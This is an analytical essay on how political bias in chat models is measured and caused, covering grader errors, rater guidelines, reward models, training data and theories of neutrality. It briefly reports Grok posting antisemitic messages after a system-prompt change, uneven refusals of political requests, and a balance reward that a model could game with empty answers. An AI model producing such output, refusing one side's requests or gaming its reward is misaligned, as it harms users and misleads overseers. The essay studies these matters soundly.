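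Small models can make large errors of this kind. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three open models classify 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5 percent of which opposed abortion according to the reference labels. Zephyr labeled 27.9 percent as opposed, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9 percent as opposed. All three misclassified opposed tweets as taking no position. Adding instructions about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1 percent. Letting it reason first raised the figure to 53.9 percent, the best result of any model but still well below the reference figure.

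A grader that made this error on chat answers would rate one-sided answers as balanced. If the error was limited to opposition to abortion, the grader would miss more conservative slant than liberal slant. The size of the error would probably be different for larger models grading chat answers, because Kotte's models are much smaller than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tweets are often terse or sarcastic.

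Other models err in the opposite direction. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2 percent of far-left articles but only 2.0 percent of far-right ones. A grader that made these errors would exaggerate a chat model's left lean. Because model graders can err in either direction, no standard correction applies to their results.

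A correct total is not enough to validate a judge. When Kotte used Zephyr to detect hate speech in tweets, it flagged 43.0 percent of them, exactly the true share. But it missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9 percent of the harmless ones, and the two errors cancelled out in the total. A grader of political slant could likewise report the right number of biased answers while missing bias against one side and wrongly flagging neutral answers as biased against the other.

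Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by giving some of the same answers to other models. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94 percent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. Most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. If two graders each passed 90 percent of pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of them. The models agreed clearly more often than that, but the human graders barely did, if they passed a similar share of pairs.

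Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of answers on which the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed. In some of these pairs, both sides received helpful answers, but one answer was notably clearer or more persuasive. Claude graded these pairs as failures, and Anthropic suggests that Claude gives more weight than GPT-5 to comparable substance and presentation. Two careful readers could also disagree about such pairs, since the instruction to be even-handed does not specify how large a difference in quality is acceptable.

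Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies should not grade their own models. He thinks a model may be unable to detect biases that come from its own training, and reports that model grades often differ from how Americans see the same answers. The public is also unlikely to trust a company's assessment of its own product. Anthropic's results show no crude favouritism, because its Claude grader placed Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. But a grader and the model it grades may treat the same words as neutral, and a second grader trained on similar text may do so too.

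People are slower and more expensive judges, and Hall accepts that companies cannot afford surveys of this size regularly. People's politics also affect how much slant they perceive. In a later round, covering models released by late summer 2025, Republicans perceived more left slant than Democrats did, although even Democrats perceived it in three of five major models. Respondents in all political groups gave their highest quality ratings to answers they perceived as unslanted, which makes it less likely that they were simply rewarding agreement.

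### Why the tests rank the same models differently

Google's models do fairly well on every test, but OpenAI's and xAI's change places:

| Test | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant seen by the public, 2025 | Most left-leaning | Least slanted | Second most left-leaning |
| Even-handed on paired prompts, 2025 | 89% | 97% | 96% |
| Only left-leaning arguments, 2026 | 80% | 7% | 40% |
| Swedish issues with mostly neutral texts, 2026 | 77 of 107 | 43 of 107 | 9 of 107 |

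Much of the difference comes from what the user asks for. In a paired prompt the user chooses the side and the model only has to serve both sides equally well, while an open question lets the model decide whether to take a side and which one. A model can therefore treat both sides equally on paired prompts and still lean one way on open questions, as Grok seems to do. It readily argues for whatever proposal it receives, which counts in its favour on paired prompts and against it on the neutral Swedish ones. When the survey's questions supplied no side, readers thought Grok chose the left, and in the late-summer round they rated it the most left-leaning model.

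A model's measured lean also depends on what it is compared with. Grok 4.3 leaned left in the Washington Post's test but looked conservative in the Swedish researchers' test. Both tested the same version, so a change of version cannot explain the difference. The Post compared Grok's arguments with those of the American left and right, while the Swedish researchers compared its texts with those of five other models. In the Post's test, too, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, although it gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. There is a separate dispute about which centre a test should use.

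OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile. The Swedish team used a version called "GPT Chat Latest", which may not be GPT-5.5. Many of the team's 77 tasks, such as reports, summaries and analyses, also call for a neutral tone, whereas a question about whether the country should do something invites a recommendation. The language and issues differed too, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

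Test settings can change how models rank even when the test questions are the same. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness. Claude's system prompt included an instruction to be even-handed, so part of its lead over GPT-5 may come from that instruction rather than from training. The study of consistency training found the opposite order, with GPT-5 helping both sides more equally than a later Claude model, Opus 4.7.

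OpenAI's estimate of bias in fewer than one response in 10,000 does not strictly contradict the Post's figure of 80 percent. The estimate covers all traffic to OpenAI's models in 2025, while the Post put contested questions to a later model, GPT-5.5. Running OpenAI's grader on the Post's answers would allow a direct comparison. If the grader's axis for asymmetric coverage works as described, it should flag many of GPT-5.5's one-sided answers.

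## How much of the lean comes from the rater instructions

A test of a finished chat model measures the combined effect of its training text, the demonstrations, the raters' own views, their guidelines and the system prompt. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by testing models before and after tuning, examining reward models, and retraining models on different feedback. None of the studies below changes only the raters' guidelines, so their evidence about the guidelines is indirect.

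### Before and after tuning

If tuning creates the lean, the base model should not have it. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some of them base models and some tuned on human feedback. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, recorded the probability each model gave to each option, and compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Their measure of similarity is

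$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Suppose there are four options and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and one that always picks the last scores zero.

| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Liberals minus conservatives |
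|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 j1-grande (base) | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 | +0.008 |
| OpenAI davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | +0.038 |

Of these four, only OpenAI's tuned model was closest to liberals. Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, but the value in its last column moved in the same direction as OpenAI's, by 0.022 compared with 0.037. OpenAI's model also became less similar to every group after tuning. It typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, while liberals disagree with one another. Optimising hard towards a majority preference would have this effect.

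The groups closest in opinion to OpenAI's tuned models were liberal, well educated and well paid, which partly matches OpenAI's published description of InstructGPT's raters. Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring too much from this, because OpenAI has not disclosed who rated its commercial models. The tuned models' answers on religion were also closer to conservatives' views. Tuning included the demonstrations, the ratings and the guidelines, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

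Rozado's results at first seem to be even stronger evidence that tuning causes the lean. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, he also gave his questionnaires to five base models. The chat models mostly scored left of centre, averaging −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass, while the base models scored near the centre.

However, the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from the scores of random answers. Base models gave unusable responses 42 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for chat models. The program that matched responses to the questionnaires' options agreed with Rozado's reading 93 percent of the time for chat models but only 56 percent for base models. If a base model leaned as far left as the average chat model but answered at random four times out of five, it would score about −0.74 and appear centrist.

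Rozado therefore calls the base-model results inconclusive. He suggests that a lean from the training text might become visible only once tuning teaches a model to answer coherently, even if the tuning itself is politically neutral. His follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), gives this idea slight support. Base models again scored near the centre on questionnaires, but they showed a very mild left lean when tested with three other methods.

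Newer comparisons have found that tuning makes models give neutral responses more often. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared matching base and tuned models from three families. The share of neutral responses rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. A neutrality guideline should have this effect, but the developers may have achieved it through demonstrations instead.

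A model that gives neutral answers may still have a political lean. Researchers had found a pattern in the internal activity of the tuned Llama 3.1 8B that made its text more partisan when they amplified it, though sometimes towards the opposite side from the one they expected. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) looked for the same pattern in the base model, and its subtitle states the conclusion that training leaves "partisan structure intact". The evidence comes from one fairly small model, but it fits the tests in which a chat model, when forced to choose, stated a preference it otherwise rarely stated.

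### What the training text contributes

Training text can give a model a lean without any raters. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist text from news sites or Reddit. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass, and right-leaning text moved them right.

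The largest shift the paper highlights was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most of the other shifts were small. For RoBERTa, Reddit text changed the social score by an average of 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Developers do not train models on one side's text alone, so the experiment shows that training text can cause a lean but not how much of a commercial model's lean it causes.

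Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the text that real models learn from. They had language models classify samples of the training data for OLMo 3, whose developer publishes the data from each stage:

| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
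| Later text training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Demonstrations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage, most of all in the demonstrations. In validation, the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left to right may be higher. But a count of documents in the preference data does not show which answer in each pair the raters preferred, so it cannot show whether the ratings push the model left or right.

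Ceron and colleagues also asked the models about 239 policy statements. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, for example towards more social welfare and environmental protection, though its position was not statistically significant on two of the eight policy issues. Tuning changed the strength of the positions but not their direction. This weakens the idea that raters created OLMo's lean, but only OLMo had data from every stage, so the result may not hold for other models.

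Across the models and datasets, the positions in the data correlated with the models' answers at 0.88 on average. This figure is less informative than it looks because it rests on eight issues and because the text collections correlate with one another at 0.96, so one model's training text would predict another model's answers almost as well. The researchers stress that they have not shown causation.

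### Demonstrations or ratings

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated the stages of tuning by testing Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during training. They asked each version 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

The demonstrations had a large, early effect. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. After training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic demonstrations, the neutral share rose by only one point, while support for immigration rose by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets, in which 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

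WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned, so a model that learns to be neutral from WildChat may be copying behaviour that OpenAI's raters had rewarded. Rozado suggests that other developers' models may have picked up their left lean from ChatGPT's answers in the same way, though he doubts that this explains every model. A guideline could therefore affect models whose developers never used it.

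Training on two popular preference datasets changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal to none, which seems to understate them slightly. In one set of runs, PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, raised support by 20 points on climate change but only 5 points on abortion. Another method raised it by 27 points on climate change and 11 on abortion.

The effect was usually small, perhaps because the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs differed in length, tone or style but took much the same position. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained one set of models with the supportive answers marked as preferred and another with the labels reversed. In the smaller Llama model, direct preference optimisation raised support on immigration by 53 points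 when the supportive answers were preferred, but moved the model only partway towards opposition when the labels were reversed. PPO barely moved it in either case, because of the penalty for departing from the starting model. A weaker penalty allowed larger changes.

The label reversal is close to an experiment on guidelines because it changes only the preferences, not the prompts or answers. But the researchers set those preferences themselves, so nobody had to decide whether an answer was balanced. A real guideline affects training only to the extent that it changes which answers raters choose.

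### Inside the reward model

Reward models show more directly what models learn from ratings. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, matched as closely as possible in style and length. Three public reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

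The researchers then trained reward models without political preference data. They started with Pythia base models of three sizes and used four datasets of true and false statements, such as scientific facts and common knowledge, after excluding the political content they found (2 percent or less). In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still preferred the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

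The preference depended on the topic. Adding each topic's effect to the overall effect in their regression gives the following differences in score, where a negative number favours the left-leaning statement:

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.371 | −0.066 |
| Renewable energy | −0.860 | −0.111 |
| Labour unions | −0.669 | −0.232 |
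| Death penalty | −0.483 | +0.151 |
| Taxation | +0.125 | +0.031 |

The two columns come from different models with different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable. Accuracy may explain part of the pattern, because left-leaning statements about climate change may agree more often with the scientific evidence. It cannot explain the whole pattern, because the models trained on facts leaned much further left on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values.

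Fulay and colleagues also tested whether the true statements merely shared a writing style with the left-leaning ones. A simple model using only short sequences of words reproduced the lean for only one of the four datasets. They did not determine what caused the lean. GPT-3.5 may also have written better left-leaning statements than right-leaning ones, which would affect all the results.

The lean may come from the base model, because a reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word or word piece in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier example, a reward model built on Gemma preferred forms of "Love" and one built on Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained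 both on the same preference data.

Christian and colleagues found the same general difference across the ten models. Reward models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, and those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement. The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even that did not close the gap with models built on Qwen.

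Llama's reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma's ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Neither set of values is specific to the left or the right, so the study does not prove that reward models inherit a political lean. It does make inheritance a plausible explanation for Fulay's results, and it means that a reward model's lean does not necessarily come from the raters.

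An inherited lean would also count twice, because the base model affects both the starting probabilities and the reward in the tuning formula. Suppose a model starts by giving answer A 60 percent of the time, and raters are evenly split, but the reward model still scores A 0.1 higher because of the inherited lean. With β = 0.1, the tuned model gives A about 80 percent of the time, although neither the raters nor their guideline favoured it.

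### Grok and the other chat models

xAI told its tutors to look for "woke ideology", so comparing Grok with other chat models might seem to show what guidelines do. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal. Seven models scored between 19 and 39. For Grok, the paper gives both a score of −22.7 and a mean of −7.81. The mean was not significantly different from zero, because Grok's scores varied nearly four times as much as those of most other models.

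Grok seems to sit to the right of the other models on this test, but the tutors' instructions are only one possible reason. xAI may use different training text, and it writes its own system prompt. Grok's answers may also depend on the sources it finds through live search, as Convovo's election test suggested. xAI chose different tutors too, and their views could matter as much as their instructions.

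Grok also differs from one version to the next. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* ranked seven leading models by how equally they treated opposed political requests. Grok 4.1 Fast came first with an average of 67.5 percent, and Grok 4.3 came last with 48.4 percent. The result of a comparison between xAI and OpenAI could therefore depend on which version of Grok is tested, and outsiders do not know whether the tutors' instructions changed between the two versions.

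In July 2025, Grok's behaviour changed quickly without new ratings. xAI added a line to the system prompt of Grok's account on X, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, the account was posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler, and xAI removed the line. In its apology, xAI said the cause was a change to the code and instructions around the model, active for 16 hours, and not the underlying language model.

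If xAI's account is right, tutors had no part in the change, since retraining a model on new ratings takes much longer. Their earlier ratings may still have affected how readily Grok followed such instructions. The posts were also far outside ordinary disputes between left and right, so the episode is weak evidence of how much a system prompt contributes to a normal political lean. But it does show that a difference in Grok's answers can't be treated as a measure of its tutors' guidelines unless the system prompt and surrounding software are the same.

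### Changing the training on purpose

Retraining a model under new rules is better evidence than comparing companies, because the researchers control what changes. Rozado fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 left-leaning passages or 32,000 right-leaning ones, and each version moved in the intended direction on his questionnaires. A third version, trained on material meant to reconcile the two sides, scored closer to the centre. These models learned from examples rather than ratings, so the results show how easily examples can shift a model's lean.

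*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* instead changed the feedback used to train the chat model. For each training topic, a language model wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the chat model's answers with these reference answers on a five-point scale. An answer scored 1 if it was clearly left-leaning, 5 if clearly right-leaning and 3 if balanced between the two. A score of 3 earned the highest reward.

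A model could get that score by giving answers with almost no content. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a broken answer earned zero and an evasive one earned little, however balanced it was. On a second set of prompts, they rewarded helpfulness alone, which discouraged the model from refusing requests from one side.

Training Qwen3-14B on only about 500 prompts of each kind raised its consistency of sentiment from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and its consistency of help from 51.6 to 95.1 percent, higher than any of the leading models tested. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which were not used in training, its score rose from 82 to 98 percent. A different model, GPT-5.5, graded the two main measures, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned to give answers that Gemini rates highly.

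The effect on left–right lean is less clear, because these scores measure equal treatment rather than lean. The researchers also had the model choose between American policy proposals. They report that its preferences became more centrist but stayed within the same range as before. A model can evidently treat the two sides' requests more fairly without a large change in the policies it picks.

The researchers report that the training preserved the model's overall helpfulness. They identify the anchors as the main risk. If the left-leaning anchor for gun control is moderate and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint is too far to the right, and the model learns to treat that midpoint as balanced. The researchers audited the anchors but did not test any written by people. They also acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue may not match public consensus.

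An instruction in the prompt had a weaker effect than training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's system prompt on even-handedness, consistency of sentiment rose but consistency of help fell by about as much. The comparison is imperfect because they tested the prompt on Claude and the training on Qwen. Still, the training results are good evidence that detailed rules for judging answers can change how a model treats each side. They do not show that earlier rules caused the unequal treatment, since new feedback could correct a lean from any source.

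### The missing experiment

To measure the effect of guidelines, a developer would have to give different instructions to otherwise similar groups of raters. All the groups would judge the same pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the developer would assign raters at random after balancing the groups by political views. Four sets of instructions would cover most of the dispute:

| Group | Instruction on political answers | What the comparison would show |
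|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The effect of raters' own judgement |
| 2 | Describe several viewpoints and do not take sides | The effect of a rule like OpenAI's in 2023 |
| 3 | Give each view space in proportion to its support | The effect of a rule like the Model Spec's |
| 4 | Look for progressive assumptions | The effect of a rule like xAI's |

The developer would train a reward model and a chat model on each group's choices, using the same base model, demonstrations and value of β. It would repeat each training run several times to measure how much the results vary by chance. It would also test a version trained only on the demonstrations. The tests should include paired prompts, forced choices, and open questions judged by people on both sides, because a guideline could make a model more neutral on one kind of test without changing its results on another.

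Suppose a model trained only on demonstrations leans left by 8 points. After further training on ratings, it leans left by 14 points if the raters had no neutrality rule (group 1) and by 6 if they had one (group 2). The raters' own judgement would then have added 6 points, and the neutrality rule would have removed 8. Comparing the model only before and after group 2's ratings would show a fall from 8 points to 6 and hide both effects. Researchers could also wrongly attribute the remaining 6 points to the rule, even though it reduced the lean.

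The rating experiment would not need to be very large. If a guideline lowered the share of raters who choose the left-leaning answer from 60 to 55 percent, about 1,500 independent choices per group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In practice the developer would need more choices, because those made by the same rater resemble each other. Detecting the difference in the trained models could be harder, especially if PPO keeps them as close to their starting point as it did in Bhatia's experiment.

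Repeating the experiment with mostly liberal and mostly conservative raters would show whether the same instructions have different effects depending on who applies them. Repeating it with a second base model would show how much the result depends on values inherited from the base model. A company that uses model graders could run a cheaper version by changing only the text the grader receives. This would directly measure the effect of the rules in systems that already use model graders, though it would not settle how human raters apply a guideline.

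## Whether an instruction to be balanced can be neutral

An experiment on rater guidelines could show whether an instruction moves a model left or right, but not whether the instruction is neutral, because people mean different things by "neutral". Political philosophers have argued about the word's meaning since the 1970s, mostly with governments in mind. Their distinctions also separate several easily confused disagreements about chat models.

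### Aims, treatment and effects

Philosophers debate whether a state can be neutral between *conceptions of the good*, meaning people's ideas of what makes a life worth living, such as those of a religion. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Patten explains that neutrality could apply to a state's intentions, the policy it adopts, or the policy's effects.

*Neutrality of aim* means that a state must not adopt a policy to make one way of life more or less successful. *Neutrality of justification* means that its fundamental reason for a policy must not involve judging the value of a way of life. *Neutrality of effects* is more demanding, because it rules out policies likely to help one way of life more than another. Suppose a city bans loudspeakers in its parks so that people nearby can sleep. The aim is neutral, but the ban hurts a church that preaches outdoors more than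 one that prays in silence. Charles Larmore and Will Kymlicka looked for neutrality in the reasons for a policy, while Joseph Raz, a critic of the ideal, thought a neutral party must help or hinder each side equally.

A company can sincerely follow a rule like OpenAI's against affiliating with one side and still release a model that leans, because the rule is about the company's aims and a lean score measures the result. A developer could also break the rule and release a model that scores zero, by deliberately pushing it to the right to cancel an inherited lean. When OpenAI called biases "bugs, not features", it was defending its aims against critics who were mostly complaining about results.

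Even a lean score leaves out some effects, such as changes in users' opinions or votes. Answers with a slight lean might persuade nobody, and balanced answers might persuade people on one side more than the other.

Patten finds neutrality of intentions too weak. Legislators might make the majority's religion the official one only to strengthen the state's authority. They would be making no judgement about the religion's value, yet the policy would plainly favour it. A chat model's developer could similarly tell raters to prefer gentle answers about a country's governing party in order to protect its own sales there.

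His alternative is *neutrality of treatment*, under which a state gives rival ways of life equivalent help or hindrance, whatever its reasons and however well each way of life then does. Paired prompts test for something close to this in chat models:

| Kind of neutrality | How a developer could violate it | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aim or justification | Writing a rule in order to help one side, or because it thinks that side is right | Rater guidelines and internal documents |
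| Treatment | Helping one side's requests more than the other's | Paired prompts |
| Effect | Releasing a model that tilts its answers, or its users' opinions, towards one side | Lean scores and persuasion experiments |

None of these is neutral about everything. Patten recalls the philosopher Thomas Nagel's objection to John Rawls, who had derived principles of justice from a supposedly neutral starting point. Nagel thought the starting point already assumed a liberal, individualistic idea of the good life. One could say the same of an instruction to describe several viewpoints and let the user decide, since it assumes that people should hear opposing views and make up their own minds. Somebody who thinks certain views deserve no hearing will find the resulting answer partisan.

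A defender can accept this. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* points out that a neutrality principle based on values such as equality or autonomy cannot require neutrality about all values. Patten calls his version of neutrality "downstream" because it follows from the non-neutral value that everybody should have a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas. He also treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh.

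It is less clear whether a company has the same reason to be neutral as a state. Patten thinks the fairness-based reason doesn't apply to individuals in the same way as to governments, and many people accept openly partisan newspapers. Fisher and colleagues think the abstract principles carry over to AI developers. The case for this seems stronger for a company with hundreds of millions of users than for a small one that advertises its politics. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a form of neutrality anyway, so it is reasonable to ask whether they can deliver it.

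### Deciding what counts as controversial

A rule about controversial topics applies only after somebody has decided which topics are controversial. That decision can't come from the rule itself, and people's views on it often follow party lines. If this is right, a rater has to make a political judgement before she can be neutral.

Suppose a user asks, "Should schools require the measles vaccine?" One rater thinks the vaccine's safety is in dispute and prefers an answer that presents doctors and vaccine sceptics as two camps. Another thinks the safety is settled and only the requirement is controversial, so she prefers an answer that describes the vaccine as safe for nearly all children and then weighs parents' rights against protecting classmates. Both raters could say that they followed the instruction to be balanced. They could disagree in the same way about climate change.

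OpenAI's exception for ideas that led to massive loss of life has a similar problem. Many opponents of abortion believe that it has killed millions of children. If they are right, an argument for legal abortion falls under the exception, and ChatGPT should not write it. OpenAI surely didn't intend this, but the exception works as intended only if fetuses aren't counted among the lives lost. Anyone who applies it therefore has to assume an answer to the central question of the abortion debate.

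Instead of leaving the decision to each rater, a developer could call a question controversial if evidence could not settle it, publish that test, and apply it without checking which party benefits. Under this test, the safety of the measles vaccine is not controversial, but whether schools should require it is. Choosing this test is still a judgement about how to treat knowledge, and someone who distrusts medical researchers will object to it. But the developer can justify the test without claiming that one party is right, which is all that neutrality of justification requires.

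Patten's account also justifies some exceptions. A state owes no neutrality to people who would deny others the opportunity that neutrality is based on, so it can refuse to be neutral about slavery without contradicting itself. This reasoning works for examples on which nearly everyone agrees, but it doesn't settle abortion, because the two sides disagree about whether a fetus is among those owed that opportunity.

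The objection succeeds against the claim that a neutrality rule involves no political judgement. It is weaker for topics that nearly everyone accepts are politically disputed, such as the top rate of income tax, because raters of different parties can at least agree that the rule applies to them.

### Finding the centre

Balance is always between particular positions. Which positions should be included, and how much space each should get, depends on the population, so an answer that is balanced for one country or decade can lean in another.

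Whether an answer seems balanced depends on the country and the period. American states are divided on the death penalty, so an answer to "Should we have the death penalty?" with equally strong arguments on each side looks fair to many Americans. Sweden abolished the death penalty decades ago and it is no longer a significant political issue there, so the same answer could seem to revive a fringe position. Most Americans opposed same-sex marriage in the 1990s and most support it today, so a model that gave each side space in proportion to its support would have had to change its answer. The choice of country also affects lean scores, as the Swedish results showed.

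One reply is that neutrality does not require a political centre that applies everywhere. A judge can be neutral between the two parties in her courtroom even though other parties appear in the next case. A chat model can likewise name the population it is talking about. If asked about the death penalty, it could note that American states are divided and that the European Union's members have abolished it, then give the arguments for both positions. The user can then see which populations the model has compared and ask about others.

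Neutrality of treatment also avoids part of the problem, because a test of equal help does not need a midpoint. If a model writes equally good essays for and against the death penalty, it has treated those two sides equally, whether the user is in Texas or Sweden. But someone still has to decide which sides to include. This example has only two, and leaves out the view that prisons should be abolished along with executions.

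Some of the difficulty remains when a developer gives each view space in proportion to its support. An American publication that followed this rule on slavery in 1840 would have had little room for people who wanted immediate abolition. Later generations will probably accept some of today's unpopular views and reject many others, and a rule based on current support treats both alike. OpenAI's Model Spec reduces this risk by including evidence as a factor and making an exception for fundamental rights, but both depend on further judgements.

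Fisher and colleagues draw on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". On this view, perfect neutrality is impossible because there is no universal centre, but some answers are still less partisan than others. For nearly any population, an answer on the death penalty that discusses deterrence, wrongful convictions and victims' families is more neutral than one that mentions only wrongful convictions.

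### When equal treatment misleads

Readers often judge how much support a side has by how much space an answer gives it. When the evidence strongly favours one side, equal space therefore creates false balance, which Fisher and colleagues call "both-sidesism", even if the developer did not intend to favour anyone.

The best-known evidence is *Balance as Bias* (2004), in which Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a sample of articles on global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explain it, although scientists were far less evenly divided. The Boykoffs attributed the equal coverage to the professional norm of balanced reporting, a neutral aim that in this case led to coverage favouring one side.

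A rater that rewards answers for giving each side two paragraphs would train a chat model to repeat the newspapers' error when a user asks, "What is causing global warming?"

One response is to tell raters to give each view space in proportion to the evidence for it, as in OpenAI's Model Spec. An answer on global warming would then name human emissions as the main cause and mention natural factors in a sentence. This again raises the question of who judges the evidence, and a critic may suspect that "follow the evidence" in practice means raters should follow people like themselves.

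A developer can partly answer that suspicion by applying the same standard to errors popular on either side. A model that corrects a conservative who blames global warming on the sun should also correct an environmentalist who claims that nuclear power kills more people than coal for the same amount of electricity. If raters reward only one of these corrections, they are treating the two sides unequally, which a test with matched false claims can detect.

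Even a perfectly consistent standard may produce unequal results, because one side may make more false claims than the other. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so a neutral model might have to include worse information to represent all of them. If one side is wrong more often, a model that follows the evidence will be scored as leaning toward the other. Readers cannot tell from the score alone whether the evidence or the raters' politics caused the lean. This is a good reason to measure lean separately on questions of value, such as the death penalty, where accuracy explains much less.

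### Declining to answer

A model that refuses to answer a political question can still favor one side. On many political questions, one option is already in force, and it stays in force if the people who want change get no help in making their case. Refusing therefore benefits people who are content with things as they are. Fisher and colleagues use this argument, among others, to show that complete neutrality is impossible.

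Fisher and colleagues give "What percentage of the overall budget should we allocate to K-12 education?" as an example of a question that a model might avoid. If the model refuses to answer, a school board member who wanted arguments for a larger share gets none. The model could instead reply that the current share is 30 percent. This reply is true in the example and makes no recommendation, but Fisher and colleagues point out that readers may take it as an endorsement of the figure.

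A defender of refusal can reply that the status quo doesn't always favor the same party. American abortion law differs from state to state, so if refusing to answer helps preserve existing law, it helps opponents of abortion in Texas and supporters in California. The same model might help the left on one issue and the right on another. The benefit is also small if users can easily find the arguments elsewhere. And a developer whose model refuses all such questions has treated the two sides equally, even if they don't benefit equally.

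This is a fair defence of a refusal policy that applies to everyone, but it fails when the refusals are uneven, as with the Trump and Biden poems. It is also weaker when the user has few other sources. Fisher and colleagues warn that a refusal could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. For the school budget, an answer with the best arguments for a larger, a smaller and an unchanged share would give the board member more than a refusal would, and would not present the current figure as the natural one. Refusal still has one clear advantage, because the model cannot misrepresent either side if it leaves both out.

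### The American executive order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), directing agencies to buy only language models that comply with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

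Under the second principle, developers must also not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The word "intentionally" means the rule is mainly about the developer's aims. A developer would break it by secretly telling raters to prefer Democratic positions, but arguably not by training a model that absorbed a left lean from internet text.

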